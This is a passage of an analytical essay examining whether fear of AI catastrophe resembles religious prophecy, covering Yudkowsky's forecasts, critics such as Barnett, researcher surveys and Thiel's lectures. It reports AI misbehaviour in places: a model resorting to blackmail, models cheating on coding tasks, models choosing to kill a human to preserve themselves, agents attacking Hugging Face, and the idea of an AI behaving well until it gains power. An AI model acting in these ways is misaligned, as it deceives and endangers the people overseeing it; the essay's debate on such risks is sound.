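Andreessen (2023), in *AI Will Save the World*, compared the people who warn about AI to a millenarian cult. He also borrowed a distinction from Prohibition in the United States, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was wicked and bootleggers supported because they could then sell it at a higher price. In the AI debate, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are people who would profit from regulation. Andreessen's own firm invests in technology, so he has money at stake on the other side.

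He wrote in the same essay that people own and control AI, like any other technology. That was a reasonable description of chatbots in 2023, but the dispute is about whether people would keep control of a superintelligence.

Farrell describes the group more calmly, as a "monocultural community" of rationalists (the people around LessWrong), longtermists (who give great weight to the interests of future generations) and Singularity enthusiasts. He says that this community has largely captured the debate about AI, and that it formed its ideas long before anyone built the models. He cites Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found that effective altruists built up the field of AI safety around their own concern with alignment. He also reports, from off-the-record conversations, that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something loosely like Vinge's singularity, and that this was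 the main reason the United States kept its most advanced chips from China.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the AI ethicist Gebru and the philosopher Torres criticize a wider group of movements. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (roughly, the hope of remaking the universe with technology), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction come from one ideology, whose values they trace to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They also argue that people building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

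Much of this critique is accurate as history. Yudkowsky's fear grew out of his hope, and he has belonged to several of the movements in the acronym. But Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, and it is of little use for judging warnings of catastrophe. It covers both people who want to build superintelligence as soon as possible and people who would bomb a data centre to prevent it, so it can't help anyone decide which of them is right.

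Gebru and Torres also give advice surprisingly close to Yudkowsky's, though the two sides disagree about nearly everything else, including what is wrong with the present. Both think companies should not be building AGI. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work instead on well-defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, and Yudkowsky considered exempting AI that works only on biology from the halt he wants.

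The comparison with a sect fits MIRI better than it fits the wider field. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, calls MIRI increasingly isolated and sums up its position as the belief that everyone else in AI safety is delusional for not admitting that humanity is obviously doomed. Soares and Yudkowsky would say that they are isolated because they are right, but both a sect and people who were right before others would say that.

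The best evidence of sect-like behaviour comes from Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who takes the danger seriously. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's certainty instead of judging his arguments. He had even encountered the view that Yudkowsky was virtually the only person who could think clearly about alignment. He later pointed to Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity", which had a big effect on readers although it contained no substantial new arguments. Garfinkel doubted that the same post by anyone else would have had nearly as much effect.

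If Garfinkel is right, a reader should count fifty people who expect doom because Yudkowsky does as not much more than one independent opinion. That is a good reason to discount a head count, but Yudkowsky's own opinion still counts, and Garfinkel did not dismiss it. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage, and called even that extremely high.

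### The dates that slipped

Yudkowsky's critics can point to a prediction that failed. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* cites his claim that a team at the Singularity Institute would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". This never happened, and the article says the failure has not deterred him from announcing that the end is near.

Garfinkel's post quotes Yudkowsky's two original forecasts. In 1999 he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought that by default it would lead to human extinction. In 2001 he expected his own team's AI to surpass the human level between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Truthdig uses the second forecast, which was a hope, to discredit his later fear. The nanotechnology forecast supports the critics better, because in it he confidently predicted doom from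 a new technology and was wrong.

Garfinkel had other examples. In the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement", which would have a few deep insights and need little computing power. Hanson asked about growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, which would make the economy a hundred quintillion times larger. Yudkowsky thought that sounded wrong except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Since then, AI has advanced with the help of enormous amounts of data and computing power, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better. (Hanson had his own miss. He praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.)

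Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked these cases and that a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He also noted that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he explained why he had taken so long to see that AI was dangerous, but not why his forecasts had been so confident.

In the first reply, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky as a forecaster, when his work was closer to an inventor's. Ngo argued that developing new ideas is much harder than predicting next year's events, so anyone who tries it will have a mixed track record. People with better records have often never made a big claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. He proposed correcting for this and then giving the corrected view a lot of weight, and he put his own credence in Yudkowsky's picture of the world at perhaps 15% or 20%.

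Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that the exact number can matter a great deal. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. At that number, preventing a pandemic that could kill everyone would matter in only one future out of 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the rest. If the chance is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. A funder who copied Yudkowsky's number, rather than only his general concern, would therefore give up on preventing pandemics.

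Garfinkel later conceded under the post that he had not done enough to support his main conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. He still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. When someone compared the nanotechnology forecast to a dumb high-school essay, Garfinkel replied that few people that age decide a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation and spend years working on the problem.

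This seems right to us about the forecaster, since anyone who has been this wrong about timing should have trouble persuading others of a figure like 99.5%. The argument in the 2025 book doesn't depend on a date, though. Its warning is conditional, as the "if" at the start of the title shows, so critics can't accuse it of slipping dates, but they also can't test it by waiting for a date to pass.

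Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The list is good evidence that people like to predict the end, but much weaker evidence about how likely extinction is. Anyone able to read it would find that humanity had survived every date on it, however dangerous some of those dates had been.

Studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses have generally found that a failed prophecy weakened belief or recruitment. Many people expect the opposite because of a famous earlier study, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted a great flood for 21 December and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Three psychologists infiltrated the group and reported that the believers became more convinced after the flood failed to arrive and began to seek converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking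 "When Prophecy Fails"*, draws on newly unsealed archives and argues that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group dissolved.

Kelly may be overstating his case. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a news report that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older work. But critics should no longer assume that a missed date makes believers more fervent, and they would have to show that it does so for the people around Yudkowsky.

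### What would count against the catastrophe view

The remaining charge, that no evidence could ever count against the belief, has some merit. The direct test is to build a superintelligence, and if the catastrophe view is right, nobody will survive to record the result. Everyone therefore has to rely on evidence from weaker systems.

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares present hardly any evidence. The nearest thing they found was a list in the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, an earlier Claude model regularly cheating on coding tasks, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT flattering its users after an update, and chatbots driving people into delusions. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, models from several companies chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. Yudkowsky and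 Soares say this is just what to expect if AIs have alien drives that mostly but not entirely coincide with being helpful.

Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is human behaviour, since Hitler was a person and people cheat, flatter and blackmail. They add that such cases are rare. They have a point that the behaviour isn't "alien", but this may not matter much. As one reader replied, a human who became superintelligent could also cause a disaster, just by wanting things other people don't.

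The dispute over rarity is more useful. Millions of people talk to AIs every day without catching them plotting to kill everyone, and Barnett and colleagues count this against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give it very little weight, because companies trained the systems until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could explain away anybody's kindness this way. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is imperfect because we have known AIs for less time than a typical coworker, and their training penalized them for seeming unfriendly.

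Each side is partly right. Suppose an AI with dangerous drives misbehaves in 1% of conversations, and a basically decent one in 0.1%. A single bad conversation is then ten times as likely if the AI is dangerous. A good conversation is only weak evidence of decency, because its chance is 99% in one case and 99.9% in the other. It takes about 250 good conversations to cancel one bad one. So it is reasonable to give one case of blackmail more weight than one pleasant chat, but the number of pleasant chats still matters.

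The one exception is an AI that behaves well because it is waiting until it has more power. It would produce good conversations at the same rate as a decent AI, so no number of them could rule this possibility out. Yudkowsky worries about this possibility most.

Yudkowsky has also said that it is easier to predict where things end up than how they get there, which is true of many things. But a commenter under Duleba's post on MIRI's communications strategy pointed out that someone who can predict the climate of 2100 doesn't have to know tomorrow's weather, but should be able to say something about 2040 and 2070. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither today's language models nor how easy it would be to make systems this capable friendly, and afterwards said their theory had always been compatible with both.

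The theory does make some claims about the stages in between. Lawfare quotes the book's claim that a mind "being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want". If that is right, AIs trained on hard tasks should sometimes pursue success in ways nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did in their July attack on Hugging Face. But Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. The scale of the attack should worry both sides, but because both theories allow for such an attack, it is only weak evidence for one over the other.

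Barnett and colleagues also attack the comparison with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to explain where the unwanted drives come from. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network, much as learning adjusts a brain. On this view, a better comparison is a child who grows up where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral, and who will very probably come to think so too. The argument does weaken the analogy with evolution, but the example works slightly against it, because medieval Christians learned that lending at interest was a sin, and some of their bankers still drew up contracts that disguised the interest.

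*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to Barnett and colleagues, accepts that arguments for doom may be hard to falsify and have little evidence behind them, but adds "This does not mean they're wrong." That is correct, but it is a poor defence of a number like 99.5%, because when nobody can check a claim, people should be less sure either that it is true or that it is false.

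Yudkowsky and Soares have said more about what supports their view than about what would make them drop it. They limit it to present techniques and the present understanding of AI, so a real advance in either could change their verdict. Yudkowsky's 2022 list also suggests some tests, though he did not offer them as such. For example, he wrote that nobody can read a goal out of a neural network. Researchers could test this by training models with secret goals and seeing whether another team can find them by looking inside the models. If such teams kept succeeding as the models became more capable, that would cast doubt on one of his main premises.

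A second, harder test is whether repairs last. Suppose OpenAI trains its agents not to repeat what they did in July. If much stronger systems still don't do it, even when they have a good opportunity and no reason to think anyone is watching, that would support Barnett and colleagues. If the behaviour returns in systems that have learned to hide it, that would support Yudkowsky. The two results could look the same from the outside for some time, so this test depends on the first.

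## Where fear of AI turns the salvation critique around

The other two claims in the salvation critique, deliverance and consolation, concern what believers get out of their belief. Both fit Yudkowsky in 2000, when he hoped to end death within ten years, but they are harder to apply to someone who expects everyone to die.

### A belief that hardly anyone wants

Critics use consolation to explain why clever people believe something on thin evidence. Sigmund Freud gave the classic version of this explanation in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), where he called religious beliefs illusions, since people hold them largely because they wish them to be true. Critics of the Singularity say that people fear death and want a machine that abolishes it, so they are too easily convinced that one is coming.

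The salvation critique only works if people want what they predict. Hardly anyone wants AI to kill their children, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation for expecting it to. Wishful thinking should instead push people towards believing that AI is safe, especially if they have built their careers on it or own shares in AI companies. Critics who take their own explanation seriously therefore have some reason to distrust the optimists (the inversion argument).

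Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has described feeling this pull himself. In 2023 he said he had come across the arguments about dangerous AI years earlier but had not taken them to heart, partly because he wanted to feel good about his own research. Yudkowsky's change of mind also went against his wishes, since it meant giving up the plan he had intended to spend his life on.

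The inversion argument removes wishful thinking as an explanation for the catastrophe view, but it gives no reason to think that the view is true. Fear can distort judgement as much as a wish can, and people often believe frightening things that are false, such as that strangers hide razor blades in Halloween apples. The argument also has exceptions. In 2000 Yudkowsky could half accept a superintelligence that replaced humanity with something better, and anyone who would welcome such a successor may still be predicting what they want.

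### What fear has to offer

Critics can reply that people benefit from fear too. Someone who thinks that the world may end soon, and that a few hundred people might prevent it, has an important job, a clear purpose and friends who understand both. They might find it hard to go back to a life in which little depended on them, even if they find the prospect of extinction unpleasant.

Some evidence for this comes from video interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published in September 2026 with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. When asked why he stays, he said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. A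 doctor in a real epidemic would give the same answer, so even if Nanda's fear gives his job its meaning, as a critic could say, that does not show the fear is unfounded.

If this kind of satisfaction produces the belief, the people who get the most of it should be the most worried. People who work on AI safety do give high estimates. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down.

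These numbers fit the opposite explanation equally well, that people who already expect a catastrophe have an excellent reason to take a job preventing one. Palisade also found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, because members of safety teams are over-represented and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know what these people believed before they took the job.

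People may also profit from fear of AI. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argued that estimates of extinction risk have no data behind them and distract people from what is really going on. She is right that nobody can calculate a figure like Hubinger's from past cases, but the same objection applies to anyone who puts the risk at zero.

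Her article also changed Hubinger's deadline. Shendruk correctly quoted him as saying "within the next decade", which runs until 2036, but then wrote "by 2030". A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the deadline as "this decade". In 2030, people may therefore hold against him a more careless forecast than the one he made.

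Belief can also require sacrifice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI, his former employer, of gambling with people's lives. Giving up a job like that is good evidence that he is sincere. It is weaker evidence that he is right, because sincere people have made sacrifices for every religion, including ones that contradict each other.

### Deliverance with a condition

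Many people who warn about AI, including Amodei and MIRI's leaders, still hope for something close to paradise. They think the same machine could end disease or kill everyone, depending on whether people solve alignment first. A critic might find that adding a hell to the old optimism's heaven makes this view even more like a religion.

The description is accurate but incomplete, because how much the hope consoles someone depends on how likely they think doom is. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 99.5% has only 0.5% left for every other future, including those in which nobody builds a superintelligence, while someone who puts it at 10% has 90% left. The charge of hoping for deliverance therefore fits people who are moderately worried, some of whom run AI companies, better than it fits Yudkowsky.

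Even the moderates may not expect paradise in most of that 90%. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* wrote that much of the probability people assign to survival comes from futures in which AI never becomes superhuman. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 10% and thinks there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes superhuman. That leaves 40% for a good superintelligence, which means they see a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if superintelligence does arrive.

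The delay Yudkowsky is asking for would also probably ruin his own chances of being saved from death by superintelligence. He was born in 1979, so if governments agreed to wait thirty years from 2026, he would be about 77 when the work resumed. If he believed in superintelligence mainly to escape death, we would expect him to ask for a shorter delay.

### Do people date AI to save themselves?

The consolation people take from the prospect of AI is hard to measure, but it should affect when they predict AI will arrive. Kevin Kelly, who joked about conveniently timed utopias, coined the "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007, naming it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Under the strict form of the law, people predict that AI will arrive around the end of their own lives.

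Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in a section of *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* called "Nerds Don't Get Raptured". Armstrong's talk at the 2012 Summit was based on the same study. Of the 257 predictions in their database, 95 included a timeline, and Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. For 55 predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) put AI within five years before or after the predictor's estimated death.

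The graph covers thirty years on either side of the expected death. If the 55 predictions had been spread evenly over those sixty years, about nine would have fallen in the ten-year band. Twelve did, which is only slightly more, so the data give no real support to the strict law.

But a wish doesn't require such precise timing. A 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 and predicts AI in twenty years would be rescued with twenty years to spare, yet this prediction counts against the law. An earlier post on the same data, *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, first made a rough estimate that most people had predicted AI would arrive some time before they died, and took this as evidence against the law. The same estimate would support Kelly's original joke that people predict utopia before they die.

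Comparing people of different ages would be a better test. If people choose dates entirely to save themselves, a 60-year-old should predict AI about thirty years sooner than a 30-year-old. If the wish to be saved has no effect, both should expect the same wait. Armstrong and Sotala's graph plots the gap between AI and death against age, so the first case would produce a flat line at zero, and in the second the gap would grow by about one year for each year of age. They reported only how many points were near zero, so their result doesn't show whether a weaker wish shifts the dates.

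The dataset error was narrower than MIRI's newsletter note suggests. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traces it to a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. Armstrong and Sotala had read the column as recording whether the person was an expert. As a result, they counted even Ben Goertzel as a non-expert, and five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and the non-expert group.

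The mistake invalidates the paper's claim that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted this and explained that he had coded the data one way and a misunderstanding had followed. The lifespan test appears unaffected, since it does not use the column and Grace doesn't mention it. But the test is small, and the data include several predictions by the same people, so its 55 predictions may come from noticeably fewer than 55 people.

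The finding that people like to put AI about twenty years away also partly survives. Armstrong sorted the predictions again for Grace's article, this time by the kind of person who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| People working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

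The people who had staked the most on AGI were the most likely to expect it soon. That could be wishful thinking, or they may have chosen to work on AGI because they already thought it was close. The data, which Armstrong called "incredibly sparse", can't show which explanation is right.

All of this concerns dates predicted by people who mostly hoped for AI. Someone who fears AI would want it to arrive later, ideally beyond the lifetimes of their grandchildren, yet Yudkowsky, who fears it, expects it within his own. He may be wrong about the date, but he is very unlikely to have chosen it because it comforts him.

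### Whether the origin explains the belief

Critics might still argue that the catastrophe view is a leftover from singularitarianism, held by people who once expected a machine to save the world and now expect one to cause a catastrophe. That is a fair summary of how Yudkowsky came to hold the view, but rejecting it for that reason would be a genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of the ring-shaped benzene molecule from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Although a daydream is a poor source for a chemical theory, experiments later supported this one.

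In a 2008 post about this fallacy, Yudkowsky argued that a belief's origin still matters when people have no better evidence for it. He also warned that people who discover a source is unreliable should not check everything it taught them and conclude that it all happens to be true. The warning applies to him, because he gave up the idea that a superintelligence would automatically be good but kept the ideas of an intelligence explosion and of nanotechnology that takes over the world in days. Readers can assess his arguments for these ideas without knowing his history, but the history is relevant when he offers only his own judgement, as with a figure like 99.5%.

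People who became worried about AI without Yudkowsky's history are a useful comparison. The oldest example is Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science. In a 1951 passage that MIRI quoted in its 2012 newsletter, he expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control. Yudkowsky was born almost thirty years later.

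Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, spent decades developing the neural networks behind modern AI and had no singularitarian past. In 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. One reason he changed his mind was that thousands of copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them at once by exchanging their internal numbers, whereas people have to explain things to each other slowly in words. He later put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. He has also said that his own impression is above 50%, but that he gives a lower number out of respect for colleagues who disagree.

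Hinton and Bengio are not entirely independent witnesses, because by 2023 Bostrom's and Russell's books had made the arguments easy to find. But Bengio had known some of the arguments for years without acting on them. Both men changed their minds because AI had become much more capable than they expected, and a movement's traditions explain that change of mind poorly.

Warnings from other famous people are weaker evidence. In September 2026, Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano is a respected researcher who has often disagreed with Yudkowsky, but the two worked on a problem together at the institute in 2012, and Hubinger used to work at MIRI.

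### What AI researchers think

A survey by Grace's group, AI Impacts, covers many more people who never belonged to the movement. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the survey's latest round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

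In one question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Most of these people have never attended a Singularity Summit or worked for MIRI, so the movement's history does not directly explain their answers. But they may have absorbed its arguments, and the 10% response rate may have biased the results. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, the average would fall below 2%. That assumption is very extreme, but worried people may well have been more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written before this round came out, Grace argued that misunderstandings had led people to underrate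 the survey's methods.

The survey supports a serious worry, but not Yudkowsky's version of it. Someone who answers 10% thinks humanity will probably be fine. Researchers also disagree widely. A quarter put the risk at 1% or less, and Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. (Mechanize, the company of Barnett and his co-authors, sponsored his post.) *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 round ran from 0% to 70%.

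The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When the survey asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. More of them were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are evidence that the movement had not converted the field to its doctrine.

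AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the answer was 2061, 45 years away. In December 2024 it was 2042, 18 years away. AI improved a great deal in between, which could explain the change. A sceptic could instead suspect habit, because 18 years is within the range that forecasters have favoured since the 1950s, but the 2016 answer was outside that range. The wording also matters a great deal. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2098.

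Kauk's own study shows why widespread agreement may not mean much. He put the same question about extinction to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. These answers shouldn't count as 241 more opinions, because the models had probably learned the figure from surveys like this one. People also copy each other, though less exactly.

The same caution applies to the public. Public First polled 2,100 American adults about AI for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity. Hardly any of them can have been singularitarians, but Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had just received heavy news coverage.

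### The charge changes sides

Safety advocates have started to accuse the people building superintelligence of believing in salvation. In *The Compendium* (2024), a long argument against the race to AGI, Connor Leahy and four co-authors divide the people driving the race into groups. These include "utopists", who want to build AGI to bring about a wonderful future, and "zealots", who regard it as a superior, godlike successor to humanity. A reader of Hanania's post made a similar complaint, arguing that there aren't many futures in which "we're all helped by a merciful machine god".

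This is the salvation critique almost unchanged, and it has the same weakness. Sam Altman's essay about a gentle singularity promises abundance, and its optimism deserves scrutiny, but calling him or Yudkowsky a believer does not show whether alignment will succeed. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compared AI companies to alchemists, arguing that the companies have recipes and high hopes but no theory of why the recipes should work. This comparison is more useful because someone could answer it by producing a theory.

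Peter Thiel, a Christian who had helped to fund Yudkowsky's institute and its Summit, attacked from the opposite side, using actual religion. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the false saviour who, in Christian prophecy, rules the world before it ends. According to recordings obtained by The Washington Post, he said that in the 21st century the Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science. He named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples.

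Thiel thinks that people frightened of nuclear war, climate change or AI will accept a world government that promises peace and safety, and that such a government would become a tyranny nobody could escape. In an interview with The New York Times that June, he said the Antichrist would take over by talking about existential risk all the time.

The political part of this argument is worth taking seriously, because the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares drafted would create an international agency that no country could veto, with force behind it, and someone could abuse that power. Defenders of the treaty can point out that it limits computer chips and AI research, not all science. People can argue about the agency's powers without the Antichrist, and bringing him in makes the argument worse, because it treats a proposal as sinister for being reassuring. Ross Douthat, who conducted the interview,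 asked Thiel whether his own investments in surveillance and military technology might be building the Antichrist's tools. Thiel said that he obviously didn't think so.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they are prophets. At the start of their book, they use an ice cube to illustrate Yudkowsky's point that endings are easier to predict than the way there. Nobody can say where each of its molecules will go in hot water, but anyone can say that it will melt. The comparison explains their claim but gives it little support, because the prediction about ice rests on experience that nobody has with superintelligence.

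They also say that the disaster is avoidable. In their book, they credit the absence of the nuclear war that many people expected in the 1950s partly to people who understood the danger and worked to prevent it. This is a good reason not to treat their warning as fatalism, but it does not quite separate them from prophets. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, they change their ways, and God spares them. Unlike Jonah, who could tell them only that God had sent him, Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons that anyone who doubts the conclusion can check.
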